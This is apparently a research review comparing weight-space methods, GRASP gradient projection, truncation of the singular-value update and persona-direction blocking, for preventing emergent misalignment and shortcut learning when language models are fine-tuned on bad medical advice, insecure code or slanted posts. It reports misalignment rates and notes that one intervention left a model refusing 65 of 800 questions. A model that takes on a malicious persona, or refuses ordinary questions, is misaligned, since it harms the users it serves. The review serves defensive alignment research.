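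In a 1.5-billion-weight model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the intervention reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from roughly 20 answers to roughly four. With so few misaligned answers, the estimate of a fivefold reduction is imprecise. The model followed the style of the training advice as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2.28 out of 5 in both cases. Deleting the same directions only while the model was answering reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 questions.

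For the third test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues collected 3,407 human-written financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They scored the slant of the model's answers on subjects such as immigration and gun control from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP reduced it to 0.397.

GRASP also scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning for the substance of its financial advice (0.99 out of 5 against 0.77), but both made the advice worse than the original model's, which scored 1.69. The projection may have helped partly by limiting how much the model learned from the posts. Comparing GRASP with a shorter run of ordinary fine-tuning that produced the same political shift would show whether the projection does more than that.

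In the medical and political tests, the dominant pair accounted for an average of 60.2% and 63.4% of the update's variance, and it was more than twice as strong as the next pair. This dominance could also come from a shared format or tone, like the topic traces that Minder and colleagues found. One test would be to take the strongest pair from a model trained on good medical advice and block it while training on bad advice. If this reduced misalignment just as much, the pair would not be specific to a malicious persona.

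### Cutting down the finished update

A developer who doesn't want to retrain a fine-tuned model can edit its weights instead. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones to get each matrix's update, then keep the update's strongest singular-vector pairs and discard the rest. If the task is in the pairs they keep and the shortcut is in those they discard, this should weaken the shortcut and preserve the task.

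Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned all the weights of three models on four existing datasets. In CivilComments, mentions of identity groups tend to accompany toxic comments. In the other three, shared words tend to indicate that one sentence implies another, that two questions mean the same thing or that evidence supports a claim. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that agree with the shortcut and examples that conflict with it. The table shows the largest reduction in this gap they achieved while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the share of pairs they kept.

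| Dataset | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20% kept) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| MNLI (implication) | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| FEVER (evidence) | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |
| QQP (questions) | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |

In their abstract, they claim up to a fivefold reduction in the gap on CivilComments with this trade-off. The largest reduction in the table is 68%, which is about threefold; a fivefold reduction would be 80%.

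The improvement in all 12 cases is still substantial. Keeping random pairs gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap, and keeping only the weakest pairs was even worse, so the ranking of the pairs matters. The method needs no group labels, but choosing the best share of pairs to keep does, because it requires measuring the gap. A developer who does not know the shortcut could not choose the share this way.

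Part of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its pretrained state. About three-quarters of the pairs were needed to account for 90% of an update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values), so keeping only 5% to 20% of them discards much of the change. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from selective removal of the shortcut. Multiplying the whole update by a number below 1 would provide the missing comparison. If that closed the gap just as well at the same accuracy, the shortcut need not lie in the weaker pairs.

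Truncation can fail on a planted shortcut. Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one, then tested the model on reviews where the marker was uninformative. Accuracy fell from 88% before fine-tuning to about 51% after it. Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs reduced the gap by only about 24%, whereas the same share reduced the gap on CivilComments by 68% in the same model. Keeping only 5% nearly closed the gap and returned accuracy almost to its level before fine-tuning, so truncation was mostly undoing the fine-tuning.

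### Strongest or weakest directions

GRASP finds the spurious factor in the strongest pair of an update, while Sun and Troitskii find it among the weaker pairs. The experiments differ in most of the ways that could affect which pair contains it.

| | GRASP | *Shortcuts in the Tail* |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 or 32 | All weights |
| Task | Writing code, advice or posts | Classification |
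| Spurious feature | A tone or attitude in most or all training answers | Shared words or identity terms in some inputs |
| Models | 1.5 and 32 billion weights | 0.5 to 7 billion weights |
| Intervention | Block one pair during a new run | Keep the strongest 5% to 20% after training |

One possible explanation is the use of LoRA. Sun and Troitskii argue that LoRA forces the task and the shortcut into the same few directions, whereas training all weights leaves the shortcut among the weaker directions. They trained LoRA models of five ranks on CivilComments and found none that matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning with a smaller gap. Restricting the rank therefore does not remove the shortcut, but these results cannot locate it within a LoRA update, because that would require truncating the update.

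Drake and Eberstadt's results give the LoRA explanation some support. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the LoRA update was 3.7 times as concentrated on the persona direction as a random update, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Misalignment fell as they allowed LoRA more directions, from 10.4% of answers at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and was 0.3% after full fine-tuning. With few directions available, training may rely on an existing persona because it cannot build a separate mechanism for the code.

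But the fully trained model was hardly misaligned, so its update reveals little about the source of misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice is more informative because it made about 22% of answers misaligned even when all weights were trained. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest pairs from that update and gradually raised the number they kept. Misalignment rose steadily and came close to its full rate by 256 pairs. The model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so 256 pairs are about 5% of those in many of its matrices. Truncation at the levels Sun and Troitskii used would probably have left this persona in place.

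The consistency of the spurious feature therefore seems a better explanation than LoRA alone. A malicious tone in every answer, or a marker on every negative review, pushes the weights the same way each time. An identity term appears in only some comments and predicts the label imperfectly, so its updates partly cancel. This explanation is still uncertain because the medical task is to give harmful advice, so the task and the persona are hard to tell apart.

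Researchers could test whether a shortcut's position among the strong, middle and weak pairs depends on how consistently the cue predicts the label or on the use of LoRA. They could train the same model with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on a classification task with a planted tone, varying the share of examples in which the tone predicts the label. They would then remove strong, middle and weak pairs in turn, keeping the total size of the removed weights equal. If consistency determines the position, the shortcut should move towards the strongest pairs under both methods as the share rises. If LoRA determines it, the two methods should differ at every share.

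### Gradient projection with different directions

GRASP removed misalignment by restricting the gradient, but Nadaf's gradient restriction had almost no effect, even though it was stricter in one respect. It blocked every update that wrote into four persona directions, whatever the input, while GRASP blocks only a single combination of input and output in each matrix.

Nadaf took his directions from activations before harmful training, while GRASP takes them from the weight update of a completed run on the same data. The persona component that Nadaf subtracted from the updates of finished models made up only 0.3% of the total weight change. GRASP's strongest pair accounted for about 60% of the variance in the medical update. Blocking a direction along which training barely changes the weights should have little effect, even if the same direction in the activations controls behaviour.

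In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own experiment, the results of projection with an activation direction support this explanation. After two passes, 3.3% of coherent answers were misaligned, close to the 4.0% after ordinary training. The rate was lower after one pass, but the model also scored much lower on the training task, so it may simply have learned less.

Nadaf's other experiments provide further, though weaker, evidence that directions taken from weights may work better than directions taken from activations. During training, he blocked a second set of directions, built from the weight updates of models that had already become misaligned. His measure of the preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for random directions. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, which could be chance and is far from the zero that GRASP achieved. The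 model also lost much of its ability to portray a harmful character on request, and its score on this fell from 9.31 to 3.50.

The remaining difference could come from which matrices each method acted on. GRASP acted on all seven adapted matrices in every layer, while Nadaf's gradient experiment trained and restricted only the two that write back into the running activations. He also found that a model allowed to learn only through the four persona directions gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. Training can therefore produce misalignment through those directions, but it can also do so through others when those four are blocked.

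A direct comparison would use Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model, the same bad advice and all seven matrices in every run. Separate runs would block his activation directions, the directions he took from misaligned models, GRASP's strongest pairs and, as a control, GRASP's second-strongest pairs. Researchers would test each model after one, two and three passes, with the same questions and grader. If only the strongest pairs prevented misalignment, the choice of directions would explain the conflict. If the activation directions now worked too, the matrices that Nadaf left out would explain it.
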